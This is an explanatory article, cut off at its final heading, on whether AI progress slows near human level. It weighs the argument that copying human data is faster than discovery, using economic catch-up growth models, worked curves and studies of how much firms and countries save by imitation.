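# Does AI progress slow once it reaches human level? Copying human competence and going beyond it

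## What is the argument that AI progress slows near human level?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved very quickly at things people already do well, such as writing prose, programming and playing board games. One argument for expecting progress to slow near human level is that much of this speed comes from copying. Developers train the best-known systems on a vast amount of human writing, and within months the systems pick up skills and facts that took people centuries to work out. On this argument, once a system has learned what that writing can teach it, it has nobody left to copy, and any further gain has to come from discovery, which is slower.

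Whether that is right affects how much time the world would have between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. *AGI* is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive tasks, though the economists Trammell and Korinek use a slightly stricter definition that requires all of them. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Neither has a precise threshold. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers can argue about when they entered the cloud, but at some point they are plainly inside it. Ord wrote in 2026 that it was already debatable whether AI had reached AGI.

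The two definitions refer to different groups of people. A system can match skilled professionals and still fall short of the best ones, so AI may still have human skills to copy after AGI arrives.

### How AI systems copy and how they discover

*Imitation learning* means training a system to reproduce recorded behaviour, such as human text or the moves of human players. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is first trained this way. As Ord described it in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, the system receives, say, the first four words of a passage and guesses the fifth. A small change to its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, then makes the correct word slightly more likely next time. Developers repeat this over trillions of words.

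*Reinforcement learning* trains a system with scores instead of examples. The system tries something and receives a reward or penalty, and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate good behaviour, as long as there is a way to rate the result. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned the board game Go by playing huge numbers of games against itself and became much better than the best human players.

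*Experience-driven learning* is the broader idea of training a system on the results of its own actions. The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton expect it to dominate the next stage of AI. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to do it, but reinforcement learning can still involve copying people. If the score comes from people who say which of two answers they prefer, the system is partly learning to match their judgement.

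### The premises

For any task, the *human range* runs from a beginner's performance to that of the best living person. The argument concerns what happens at the top of that range:

1. People have left a record of much of their competence, in books, code, game records and other data.
2. Copying competence from a record is cheap.
3. The record ends near the best human performance.
4. To go further, a system has to discover things that are not in the record.
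5. Discovery is slower than copying.

Conclusion: AI improves quickly until it is near the best human performance, and more slowly after that.

*Catch-up progress* is improvement by copying existing competence, and *frontier expansion* is improvement beyond the best existing competence. The *catch-up slowdown* is the predicted drop in speed when AI moves from the first to the second.

The first two premises are the least contentious. Many twelve-year-olds can learn calculus, but very few people in history could have invented it. AI companies also copy one another. *The Sample Efficiency Black Hole*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues that trailing developers easily get within months of the leaders because they can train on the leading models' answers.

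Premise 3 is harder to assess because a record can run out in two ways. It may hold no examples of work better than the system's own, or developers may have used up the good text. Only the first limit is tied to human level, since a shortage of text could slow a system that is still well below that level or one that has already passed it in some fields.

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) challenges the quality reading by listing ways in which a pure imitator could outperform the people it imitates. One is interpolation, in which a model combines different people's responses to reliably answer a question that none of them could. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. It did some of what its programmers tried to do when playing chess,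 such as considering how a game might play out, but beat them by doing so much faster and more accurately. A model might likewise learn general habits of reasoning from human text and apply them with fewer mistakes. These replies suggest that human data doesn't set a sharp limit at the top of the human range, but they don't show that a system can keep improving indefinitely on the same data.

On the quantity reading, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* grants that data shortages will slow AI progress. But it argues that an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, would not depend on an ever-growing supply of text. The loop would instead run on software progress, which means getting the same capabilities from less computing power and less data.

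The argument depends mostly on premise 5. Discovery can be slow because good ideas are hard to find, or because testing them takes time in a laboratory, a market or a hospital. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that the outside world limits how fast AI can advance. He said two developments would count against this view, AI skill that carries over from games to more open-ended tasks and truly convincing simulations. Either would make experience easier for AI systems to get. Premise 5 looks weakest for games like Go, where a computer can already get that experience by playing millions of games inside a data centre.

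### The comparison with economic growth

Countries' economies follow the same pattern. A poor country produces little per worker, but it can grow very fast if it can bring in better machines, seeds and management methods that already exist elsewhere. China's economy grew at roughly 9 percent a year for about four decades, doubling its output every eight years. Economists call this catch-up growth, and in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* the researcher Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that it has produced double-digit rates many times. A rich country has no such methods left to import, so its income per person rises about as fast as people somewhere come up with new ones. In the United States, that has been about 2 percent a year, or a doubling every 35 years.

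In this comparison, an AI system in training is like a poor country, and the human record is like the technology that country can import. The comparison supports a slowdown better than a halt. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* notes that in older economic models, growth per person ended once a country reached the limit of existing technology, yet economies at that limit have kept growing at a slower but fairly consistent rate. Part of the explanation is that many people can use a new idea at once, so one researcher's result helps others find the next. The comparison may mislead on this point, because once AI systems catch up with human researchers, very large numbers of them can join the search for new ideas.

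### Who has made the argument

Ord makes the argument most clearly in *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk updating his book on threats to humanity's future. He argues that training on text rapidly raises language models towards the human level, because that is the level of the people who wrote it, but that the models may then level off. They could still beat any individual in some ways, such as by covering more subjects or writing faster, but "without some new approach" they might not exceed the best person in each field. Ord also suggests that even if developers switched to other kinds of training, improvement might return to its earlier, slower pace.

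By the 2025 interview, Ord thought progress had already slowed once, around GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. According to press reports, OpenAI had been disappointed with a successor that used ten times as much computing power. This slowdown gives the argument only limited support, because GPT-4 was well short of expert level in many fields and so still had better people to copy. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested another explanation, that companies were running short of good text. Ord said the slowdown was difficult to measure. AI also kept improving by other means, chiefly reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer before they answer.

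A third version, from July 2026, appears in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of another interview. It separates tasks by whether a model's answers can be checked. Recent leaps have come mostly in mathematics and coding, where a model can attempt a problem repeatedly, have its answers checked, and learn from what worked. For skills without such a check, Ord sees little theory of how a system would become superhuman.

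People make a similar argument in online discussions of AI risk, usually claiming that performance above human level is possible but much harder to reach.

### The older view: human level is nothing special

Before language models, many people who worried about advanced AI expected it to pass through the human range without a pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of AI, illustrated the thinking behind this in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay from May 2008. He drew a scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left-hand end and a long stretch of line to the right of them, whereas people tend to imagine a scale with the village idiot at the bottom and Einstein at the top. He reasoned that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and perhaps some minor genetic differences, while the gap in design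 between either of them and a chimpanzee is far larger. He also thought human brains were poorly suited to science, since they have to work so hard to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was shown the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be way off to the right.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compared AI to a train, and human level to a station it might pass through without slowing down.

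Yudkowsky's diagram shows distances but no dates. To forecast from it, we must also assume that AI moves along the line at a steady or rising speed, and Ord disputes this assumption. Even if the human range is tiny compared with what is possible, AI could still slow down there, because the training data falls within that range.

In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein, but pointed out that the years in question were under 7 percent of AI's 75-year history. His concession doesn't settle the matter in Ord's favour, because the human range may just be wider than Yudkowsky thought. In that case AI would take years to cross it and then carry on at the same speed, whereas the copying argument predicts a quick crossing and slow progress afterwards.

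### Stopping, slowing, and slowing only for imitators

To tell whether progress has slowed, we need a scale that extends beyond the best human. Chess and Go have one in the *Elo rating*. The difference between two players' ratings gives the expected score per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. For a lead of *d* points, the expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A 200-point lead gives about 0.76, whether the players are rated 1,200 and 1,000 or are two programs at 3,200 and 3,000 that no human could beat. A program that gained 100 points a year before it passed the world champion and 40 a year afterwards would have slowed down on this measure. An exam marked out of 100 can't show this, because every strong candidate scores near the top.

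People often confuse three claims about human level. The strongest is that AI progress stops there. This is false as a general claim, since AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players in Go. AI also disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős on distances between points by connecting areas of mathematics that nobody was known to have linked. In his talk, Ord suggested a plateau only for language models, and only if no new approach came along.

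A more modest claim is that progress continues past human level but more slowly, whatever the training method. This is different from ordinary diminishing returns. In Ord's account of the measured trends, halving a language model's remaining error at predicting text takes about a million times as much computing power, and that relationship does not depend on human ability. Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns* says that returns in AI have diminished from the start. Evidence for a catch-up slowdown would have to show that progress slows near the top of the human range by more than ordinary diminishing returns would explain.

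The last claim is that the slowdown affects only systems that learn by imitation, so changing the training method removes it. AlphaGo Zero fits this claim well. Ord has doubts because of how reinforcement learning has performed beyond a single game. DeepMind's early work on Atari video games produced a method that could train about 50 agents, but each could play just one game, and skill at one game helped little with the others. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a return to reinforcement learning might therefore bring slower gains, confined to narrow areas. He also told the interviewer that progress might instead speed up. Developers might let a model reason at great length, train it to give the resulting answers immediately, and repeat the cycle, much as AlphaGo Zero's training did with moves. Ord put the chance of that exact recipe working at perhaps 10 percent, and thought there was a substantial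 possibility that something like it would lead to explosive improvement.

How widely any such method could be used depends on how hard it is to find out whether an attempt succeeded. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests immediately. In Ord's example, an AI learning to run a profitable café the same way would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first.

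## Why would copying be faster than discovering, and what curve would result?

Someone who wants to run a profitable café can avoid most of those failures by studying one that already makes money. The existing café shows that a profit is possible. The newcomer can see its menu, prices and opening hours, and doesn't have to try the earlier ideas its owner may have lost money on. A discoverer has none of these advantages, and may spend years on a problem that has no solution.

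*Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) proves that, on some specially constructed tasks, a learner that watches an expert needs exponentially fewer attempts than one that relies on trial and error alone. The learner can see the expert do the task but can't see which actions the expert chooses. It learns one step at a time, looking for the action that makes its own situation match the expert's at the same point.

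A combination lock shows why copying is faster than discovering. Suppose the lock has ten steps with ten options at each, and opens only if every choice is right. Someone guessing blindly has ten billion possible sequences to try. Someone who watched the mechanism move as the owner opened the lock can solve it one step at a time, trying options until the mechanism looks right, and needs at most a hundred attempts. An eleventh step would give the guesser ten times as many sequences to try but add at most ten attempts for the watcher.

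Copying doesn't help with a problem that nobody has solved. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says the quality of the demonstrations sets a performance "ceiling" for imitation, so even a perfect copy of an expert repeats the expert's mistakes. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this ceiling, but it needs so many attempts that it is often impractical when each one is slow or expensive.

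### How economists model catch-up

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wrote a simple equation for how a follower catches up. Their evidence came from American farming, where better educated farmers took up new methods sooner because they could follow the technical literature and tell promising ideas from bad ones. In the equation, *A* is the level of technology a country uses and *T* is the best level available to it:

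d*A*/d*t* = *c*(*T* − *A*)

The left-hand side is the speed at which *A* rises. The number *c* is the speed of copying, which is higher where people are better educated. A country improves faster the further behind it is.

Suppose *c* is 0.05 and the best available technology improves by 2 percent a year. A country whose technology is a third of the best level grows at 10 percent a year. By the time it has reached half the best level, its growth has fallen to 5 percent. Growth keeps falling until the best technology is only 40 percent ahead. The country then grows at the same 2 percent as the frontier, so the gap stays at 40 percent. Better education would shrink this lasting gap but wouldn't change the long-run growth rate. If the frontier stood still, both the gap and the country's growth would shrink towards zero.

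Nelson and Phelps called their models "excessively simple". They took the frontier's growth as given, so the equation doesn't explain where new techniques come from.

Barro and Sala-i-Martin, in *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (1995; journal version 1997), attributed the follower's slowdown to the cost of copying. In their model, copying is cheaper than inventing "over some range", but its cost tends to rise as fewer uncopied ideas remain. One likely reason is that people copy the easiest things first. In the simplest form of their cost formula, a country that already has 90 percent of the leader's ideas pays three times as much to copy another idea as a country that has 30 percent.

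Something similar seems to be happening to AI developers. According to Forethought, companies that supply training data have moved from crowdsourced work to demonstrations by credentialed experts. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Forethought calls the best data that people can readily supply the "human-quality ceiling". Developers can get better data from experts, or from things experts have made, such as complex software, until they reach that ceiling. To go beyond it, they have to create data better than any that exists, for instance by having an AI system think for a long time about each demonstration.

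### A worked curve for AI

A follower in Nelson and Phelps's equation can't overtake the leader, because it never invents anything. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, used a version in which a country's growth is the sum of its own innovation and its catch-up. An equation of the same kind can illustrate the argument about AI. Let *A* be a system's skill at some task, *H* the level of the best human, *c* the speed of copying and *r* the speed of discovery:

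- below human level, d*A*/d*t* = *c*(*H* − *A*) + *r*
- above human level, d*A*/d*t* = *r*

In this example, *H* is 1, *c* is 0.5 a year, *r* is 0.1 a year, and the system starts at 0. The figures and the scale are only illustrative. A skill of 2 is as far above the best human as the best human is above the starting point.

Up to human level, the solution is *A* = 1.2 × (1 − e^(−0.5*t*)), where *t* is the time in years. *A* reaches 1 when *t* is 2 × ln 6, or about 3.6 years.

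| Years from the start | Skill | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 3.6 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 13.6 | 2.00 | 0.10 |

The system takes less than four years to match the best human and ten more to go the same distance again. Its progress slows gradually on the way to human level, because each gain leaves less to copy, so there is no sudden drop in speed at that point. The first tenth of the climb takes about two months and the last tenth nearly ten months. Beyond human level, every tenth takes a year.

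On this curve, growth has already halved when skill reaches 0.6, which fits the slowdown that Ord thinks happened around GPT-4. Ordinary diminishing returns would fit it too. A slowdown at that point would be too early for an argument that predicts a sudden drop at the top of the human range.

Benhabib and Spiegel also considered a version in which a follower that is very far behind catches up slowly, because it can't yet use advanced technology. Catch-up is then fastest for followers that are a moderate distance behind. In data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, this version fitted better than Nelson and Phelps's. It implied that 27 of the countries had too little schooling in 1960 to keep pace with the United States, and 22 of those did fall further behind.

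AI systems may have the same difficulty, since a system that can't yet follow a sentence will learn little from a physics textbook. To represent this, we can replace the copying term with 2*A*(1 − *A*). Growth then starts at 0.1, rises to 0.6 halfway to human level and falls back to 0.1 at human level, which the system reaches after about 2.8 years. Somebody watching the first half would see progress speeding up and might expect the acceleration to continue.

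### What the slowdown depends on

The curve bends if we assume that discovery is slower than copying, that the speed of discovery stays constant, and that copying can reach only a fixed level.

The size of the slowdown depends on the ratio of copying to discovery. Initial growth is 1 + *cH*/*r* times as fast as growth after the crossing, or 6 times as fast with the figures above. If *r* were 0.5 instead of 0.1, growth would only halve, from 1.0 to 0.5, and the system would get from 1 to 2 in two years. Go may be a case like this.

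The claim that progress stops at human level amounts to setting *r* to zero, in which case the system would approach that level but never quite reach it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes instead that there is "no human ceiling", partly because there seems to be no principled argument for progress to end at human level. This supports an *r* above zero, but not any particular value.

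Keeping *r* constant could take rapidly growing effort. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. The estimate multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, then rounds down. If each equal step in capability needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, capability rises one step a year. If capability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially.

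Suppose *r* starts to double every year once the system reaches human level, perhaps because AI is speeding up its own research. The system then goes from 1 to 2 in about three years, less time than it took to reach human level. Growth still slows to 0.1 a year at human level, but it passes its original rate of 0.6 after about two years and seven months.

In that example *r* rises with time. It could also rise with the system's skill, if more capable systems are better at discovery. All the cases in this table start from growth of 0.1 a year at human level:

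| Speed of discovery above human level | Years from skill 1 to skill 2 |
|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1 | 10 |
| Rises in proportion to skill | 6.9 |
| Rises with the square of skill | 5 |
| Doubles every year | 3 |

When *r* rises with the square of skill, the formula gives infinite skill ten years after the crossing, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues note that in real systems, obstacles usually slow growth long before any such date, producing an S-shaped curve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that growth could level off well below the limits of intelligence, and lists missing training data among the possible causes. A lack of data could therefore slow AI twice, near human level and again much higher up.

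Forethought's forecast combines a lower *r* with one that grows. Forethought expects a one-time slowdown when training data passes the human-quality ceiling, because better data becomes harder to make. But it argues that this delays every later stage by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken four, two and one years. If each takes 50 percent longer, they take six, three and one and a half years, and progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion. It also notes that data in many areas is already close to the ceiling, so if software progress hasn't slowed in those areas, the effect is probably small.

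The forecast relies on the handicap staying the same. If good data became harder to make with every step beyond human level, the delays would grow and could cancel the acceleration.

The remaining assumption is that copying can take a system only as far as the best human. A model that combines many people's knowledge, or makes fewer mistakes than they do, might get further by copying the same record. Suppose copying could take it to 1.5. It would pass the best human after about 1.8 years, still growing at 0.35 a year, and growth wouldn't fall to 0.1 until it reached 1.5. The slowdown would still happen, but well above human level. If the system's own best work were added to the record, the limit would keep rising as the system improved.

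The human level could also rise because people keep improving. If the best human gained 0.2 a year, twice what the system gains from its own discoveries, the system would settle 0.2 behind and never overtake. This is Nelson and Phelps's lasting gap. It seems unlikely for most skills, since the best human performance rarely improves that quickly.

The equation also treats copying and discovery as separate activities, but a developer can move staff and computers from one to the other. In one variant of Benhabib and Spiegel's model, a country may put all its skilled people into imitation until it gets close enough to the leader, then move them all to innovation. With the figures used here, copying adds more than discovery until skill reaches 0.8. If a developer shifted its resources to discovery at that point, *r* would rise as the gains from copying shrank, and growth would fall by less than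 the basic curve suggests.

### Why an average hides the bend

The curve describes one skill, but people usually judge AI by its performance across many. If those skills reach human level at different times, the average curve can look quite different from the curve for any single skill.

Suppose AI systems learn a large number of skills, each along the basic curve, with starting dates spread evenly over ten years. Progress on each skill slows from the start until it reaches human level, and never speeds up again. But the average across all skills grows faster each year for the whole ten years, because new skills keep entering their fast early phase. Its growth is about 0.05 a year after one year, 0.11 after five and 0.16 after ten. The average then slows because no new skills are left to start. Its growth falls from 0.16 to 0.1 over the next three and a half years, a drop of less than half,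 whereas growth in each single skill fell to a sixth of its starting value.

A steady or accelerating average is therefore consistent with a slowdown near human level, but it isn't evidence of one, because skills that never slowed could produce a similar average.

New methods can hide a slowdown in the same way. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) divides recent progress into two parts, the base model and the training that teaches it to reason before answering. It argues that base models improved exponentially until about 2023, then levelled off because further scaling cost too much, while reasoning kept overall growth going. The paper proves that a model of this kind can produce a curve broadly consistent with data from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Because the paper attributes the levelling off to cost, it isn't evidence that copying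 stopped producing gains at human level. The paper forecasts that exponential progress will end if breakthroughs like reasoning stop.

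## How much do firms and nations save by imitating?

The speeds in these examples are invented, but economists have measured how much real companies save by copying. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner made the first such study, *Imitation Costs and Patents*, in 1981. For 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States, they compared the cost and time of the original with those of a legal imitation. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the researchers used detailed estimates from the firm that had introduced the product.

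Mansfield later reported in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitating a product cost, on average, about 65 percent as much as inventing it and took about 70 percent as long. But for about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much as the original, and for about one in seven, it cost at least as much as inventing the product.

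An average saving of a third is consistent with copying being much easier than discovering, because the figures include the costs of building a factory and launching the product, which an imitator still has to pay. Suppose the inventor spent 50 on research and 50 on the factory and launch. An imitator that spends 65 in total, including the same 50 for the factory and launch, spends only 15 on research, 70 percent less than the inventor.

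The sample also included only products that had reached the market. Inventors pay for failed projects too, which imitators can choose not to copy. Including failures would probably have made copying look even cheaper.

### Which inventions are cheap to copy?

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked companies in about 130 industries what it would cost to match a competitor's innovation, as a share of what the competitor had spent on research and development (R&D). The table shows the number of industries by typical answer, for the hardest and easiest kinds of product to copy. It covers the 127 industries with usable responses.

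| Cost of copying, as a share of the original R&D | Major patented product | Typical unpatented product |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 5 | 67 |
| 51 to 75% | 17 | 40 |
| 76 to 100% | 63 | 15 |
| More than 100% | 30 | 5 |
| Impossible to copy in time | 12 | 0 |

In a third of the industries, respondents thought that copying a major patented product would cost more than inventing it or couldn't be done in time. Patents explain only part of the difference between the columns. Even without a patent, copying a major product cost more, relative to the original R&D, than copying a typical one. It also took longer, usually one to three years, compared with six to twelve months for a typical unpatented product.

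Drugs are close to the opposite extreme, because a drug can be very hard to discover and easy to copy. The inventor has to find a promising molecule and then show in trials on patients that it is safe and effective. According to Mansfield, without patents, rivals could often have worked out a new drug's composition and started producing it quickly and fairly cheaply. Firms in the 1981 study estimated that patents raised the cost of imitating a drug by about 30 percent, but the cost of imitating electronics and machinery by only about 7 percent.

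When a drug's patents expire, other companies can sell generic versions, which contain the same active ingredient. A generic manufacturer has to show that its version delivers that ingredient to the body in the same way, but it doesn't have to repeat the search for the drug or the large trials that showed it worked. It therefore saves far more than the average in Mansfield's sample.

Guided missiles were expensive to copy with or without patents. Levin and colleagues suggested that such complex products are hard to reverse engineer (to take apart and work out how they were made).

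### Why imitators need researchers

The same survey asked companies how they learned about their rivals' technology. They rated doing their own R&D highest, at 5.0 out of 7 for new products. Reverse engineering scored 4.8 and talking to the rival's employees 3.6. This is surprising at first, since copying is supposed to avoid the expense of R&D.

The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that companies do some of their research to build *absorptive capacity*, the ability to use technology that others have developed. A firm with no chemists can't do much with a rival's chemical patent. The educated farmers Nelson and Phelps described had a similar advantage when they read about new crops and methods.

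Few companies have enough of this ability to copy the most important inventions. In the typical industry, respondents thought that only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation. Lack of skill also helps explain why some products in Mansfield's sample were no cheaper to imitate than to invent. In many of those cases, the inventor's long experience with related products had given it know-how that its patents didn't disclose.

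Money spent on copying may also make the imitator better at inventing later. One person who tested an early version of the survey told Levin and colleagues that working to understand a competitor's product could strengthen a company's own research in other areas.

### Do poor countries catch up?

For most of modern history, poor countries did not grow faster than rich ones, although they should have if copying is cheaper than inventing. Between 1870 and 1990, the ratio of income per person in the richest countries to that in the poorest rose fivefold. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) describes this as a major challenge to economic models in which copying technology is easier than developing it.

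They also found that incomes in rich and poor countries moved apart by 0.5 percent a year from 1985 to 1995, but moved together by 0.7 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. At that later rate, it would take about a century to close half of the proportional gap. Countries with similar schooling, policies and institutions have converged at closer to 2 percent a year, which would halve the gap in about 35 years. Copying seems to work much better when countries share these conditions.

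Some of the narrowing did not come from copying. Kremer and colleagues attribute it partly to slower growth in the richest countries. Imam (2026), in *Convergence from Above*, estimates that close to a third of the measured convergence between 1960 and 2019 occurred because countries with higher incomes than their investment, schooling and populations could support fell back towards a lower level.

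Economists also disagree about whether the change is real. In *Converging to Converge?*, Acemoglu and Molina (2021) argue that it appears only because Kremer and colleagues didn't allow each country its own long-run income level. Kremer and colleagues reply that allowing this removes the differences they want to study. The trend may also have ended. The University of Manchester's Global Development Institute found that inequality between countries' average incomes fell from 1990 to about 2015 and has been flat since.

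Manufacturing once seemed to be a clear case of successful copying. *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing* (Rodrik, 2013) studied output per worker in 118 countries and found that factories in poor countries were catching up at 2.9 percent a year, regardless of their country's policies or institutions. At that rate, half the gap would close in about 24 years.

Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2026) reassessed the finding in a paper with the same title, using newer data on 68 countries, and found no such convergence between 1990 and 2018. They think the earlier result came from the way companies report their workers. In poor countries, registered firms often employ people off the books and probably leave them out of survey answers. If a firm reports fewer of its workers but produces the same amount, output per worker appears to rise. When Herrendorf and colleagues removed the countries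 where the most workers had dropped out of the old data, the convergence disappeared. They did find modest catch-up in farming and in services such as retail and transport.

The newer data seem better suited to this question because they include informal and self-employed workers. That leaves little support for the idea that poor countries catch up automatically wherever there is something to copy.

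### When fast growth ends

The copying argument also predicts that countries which do catch up will slow as they approach the leader. Eichengreen, Park and Shin (2013), in *Growth Slowdowns Redux*, looked for the incomes at which this happens. They counted a slowdown when three conditions held:

- income per person had grown by at least 3.5 percent a year for seven years;
- growth over the next seven years was at least 2 percentage points lower;
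- income per person was above $10,000, in 2005 dollars adjusted for differences in prices between countries.

Growth fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The slowdowns clustered at incomes of $10,000 to $11,000 and again at $15,000 to $16,000. On average, countries that slowed had about two-thirds of the leading country's income, which is roughly where one would expect a slowdown under the copying argument. Countries were less likely to slow if more of their people had at least a secondary education, or if high-technology goods made up more of their exports.

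The clusters are less reliable than they look. The lower one starts exactly at the $10,000 cut-off, so we can't tell whether slowdowns were just as common below it. Austria and Mexico are in that cluster only because revised data raised their incomes slightly above the cut-off. The same revision moved South Korea's main slowdown from 1997, at an income of $17,843, to 1989, at $10,570.

The World Bank's *Middle-Income Trap Hinders Progress in 108 Developing Countries* (2024) puts the usual stalling point much lower, at about a tenth of American income per person. A country at that level still has a great deal to copy, so if it stalls there, the reason must be something else, such as weak schools, poor government or too little investment. Not every country stalls there. China's income per person rose from 29.2 percent of the American level in 2021 to 33.5 percent in 2026, according to an article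 on interest.co.nz.

*Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on income. *Regression to the mean* is the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones, because luck and temporary conditions helped produce the unusual ones. Pritchett and Summers found that countries' growth rates behave this way. If a country grows 3 percentage points faster than average in one decade, a reasonable forecast for the next is about 1 point faster than average.

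"Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean" lists 28 periods in which a country's income per person grew by more than 6 percent a year. The typical period lasted nine years, and typical growth afterwards was 2.1 percent a year, about the world average. Some of these periods ended while the country still had plenty left to copy. Ecuador's income per person grew by 6.6 percent a year from 1970 to 1978 and then shrank slightly.

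Pritchett and Summers also compared the two explanations directly and found that fast growth predicted a slowdown much better than income did. For a country with China's 2011 income, about $7,000 per person, but only average growth, they estimated a 4.5 percent chance of a slowdown. Raising the country's income to $20,000 increased the chance to 5.7 percent, while raising its growth to China's rate instead increased the chance to 14.4 percent.

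This result weakens the case that growth slows at any particular income, but it doesn't rule out copying as a cause. A country that is copying quickly will also grow quickly, so its growth rate may partly measure how much it is copying. Still, a slowdown after a period of fast growth is weak evidence that a country has run out of things to copy, because most fast growth ends, whatever income the country has reached.

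### South Korea, Japan and Taiwan

The strongest examples of catch-up come from East Asia. This table gives average yearly growth in income per person from Pritchett and Summers's data, which divide each economy's history at the points where its growth changed most:

| Economy | Period of fast growth | Growth per year | Growth per year in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–1970 | 9.0% | 3.4% |
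| Taiwan | 1962–1994 | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| South Korea | 1962–1982 | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| South Korea | 1982–1991 | 8.4% | 4.4% |

South Korea's income per person rose about sevenfold in the 29 years to 1991. Its growth rate rose after 20 years and then dropped by almost half, whereas in Nelson and Phelps's equation it would have fallen steadily. This looks more like Benhabib and Spiegel's version, in which countries catch up fastest when they are moderately far behind.

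The later slowdown may have had more than one cause. Eichengreen and colleagues describe two stages, one at the end of the 1980s and one around the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. A financial crisis can slow a country's growth no matter how much technology it still has to copy.

Japan also slowed twice. The first slowdown, around 1970, followed a decade in which income per person more than doubled, and growth remained respectable afterwards. The second came in the early 1990s, and growth never returned to its earlier pace. Imam notes that economists have linked this second slowdown to Japan's population, investment and productivity. In both countries, the timing fits both the copying argument and regression to the mean fairly well, so neither country's history can distinguish between the two explanations.

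### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Institutions are the clearest difference between a country and an AI system. The World Bank's *The Middle-Income Trap* (2024) advises countries to begin with investment, then bring in foreign technology, and finally add their own innovation. It warns that powerful companies and state-owned firms can obstruct these changes. A language model in training has no such firms to resist a better method, so the failure of many poor countries to catch up is weak evidence that AI would fail to learn from the human record.

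Investment complicates the comparison because countries that are catching up also build factories, roads and power stations, so their growth doesn't come from copying alone. Eichengreen and colleagues found that slowdowns were more likely after very high investment, perhaps because a country can't keep raising it. The equivalent in AI is spending on computing power. If that spending stopped rising, progress could slow at whatever level AI had reached, even if there were still plenty of human skill left to copy.

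The effect of patents doesn't apply well to AI either. Patents make it more expensive to copy a particular invention, but nobody holds a patent on writing clearly or doing algebra. Copyright can limit which texts a developer may use, though a model can often learn the same skill from other texts. In this respect, an AI developer is more like a generic drug manufacturer than the average firm in Mansfield's sample.

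The problem of know-how does apply to AI. Inventors stayed ahead when their rivals couldn't find what they needed in the patents, and the human record also omits much of what skilled people do. A surgeon's written notes don't contain everything the surgeon notices during an operation. In skills like surgery, AI could run out of material to copy while it is still well below the best human. The expert demonstrations that developers already buy may fill part of this gap, much as hiring a rival's engineers does for a company. Respondents to the 1987 survey rated such hiring at about 4 out of 7 as a way to learn about new products, lower than doing their own research.

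Absorptive capacity probably applies to AI as well, and it could make the slowdown smaller. If learning to follow existing mathematics also makes a system better at finding new mathematics, it will be making discoveries faster by the time it has nothing left to copy.

The measured slowdowns are milder than the one in the worked curve, where growth fell to a sixth of its starting rate. Mansfield's imitators took 70 percent of the inventors' time, so a firm that switched from copying to inventing would go about 70 percent as fast. Growth fell by roughly half in South Korea and Taiwan and by a little over 60 percent in Japan. These figures probably understate the full effect, because the firms' figures leave out failed inventions and South Korea's incomes were still far below American ones when its growth slowed. If its growth settled at the 2 percent typical of the United States, that would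 be about a quarter of its fastest rate.

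## How much cheaper is it to copy a leading AI model than to train one first?

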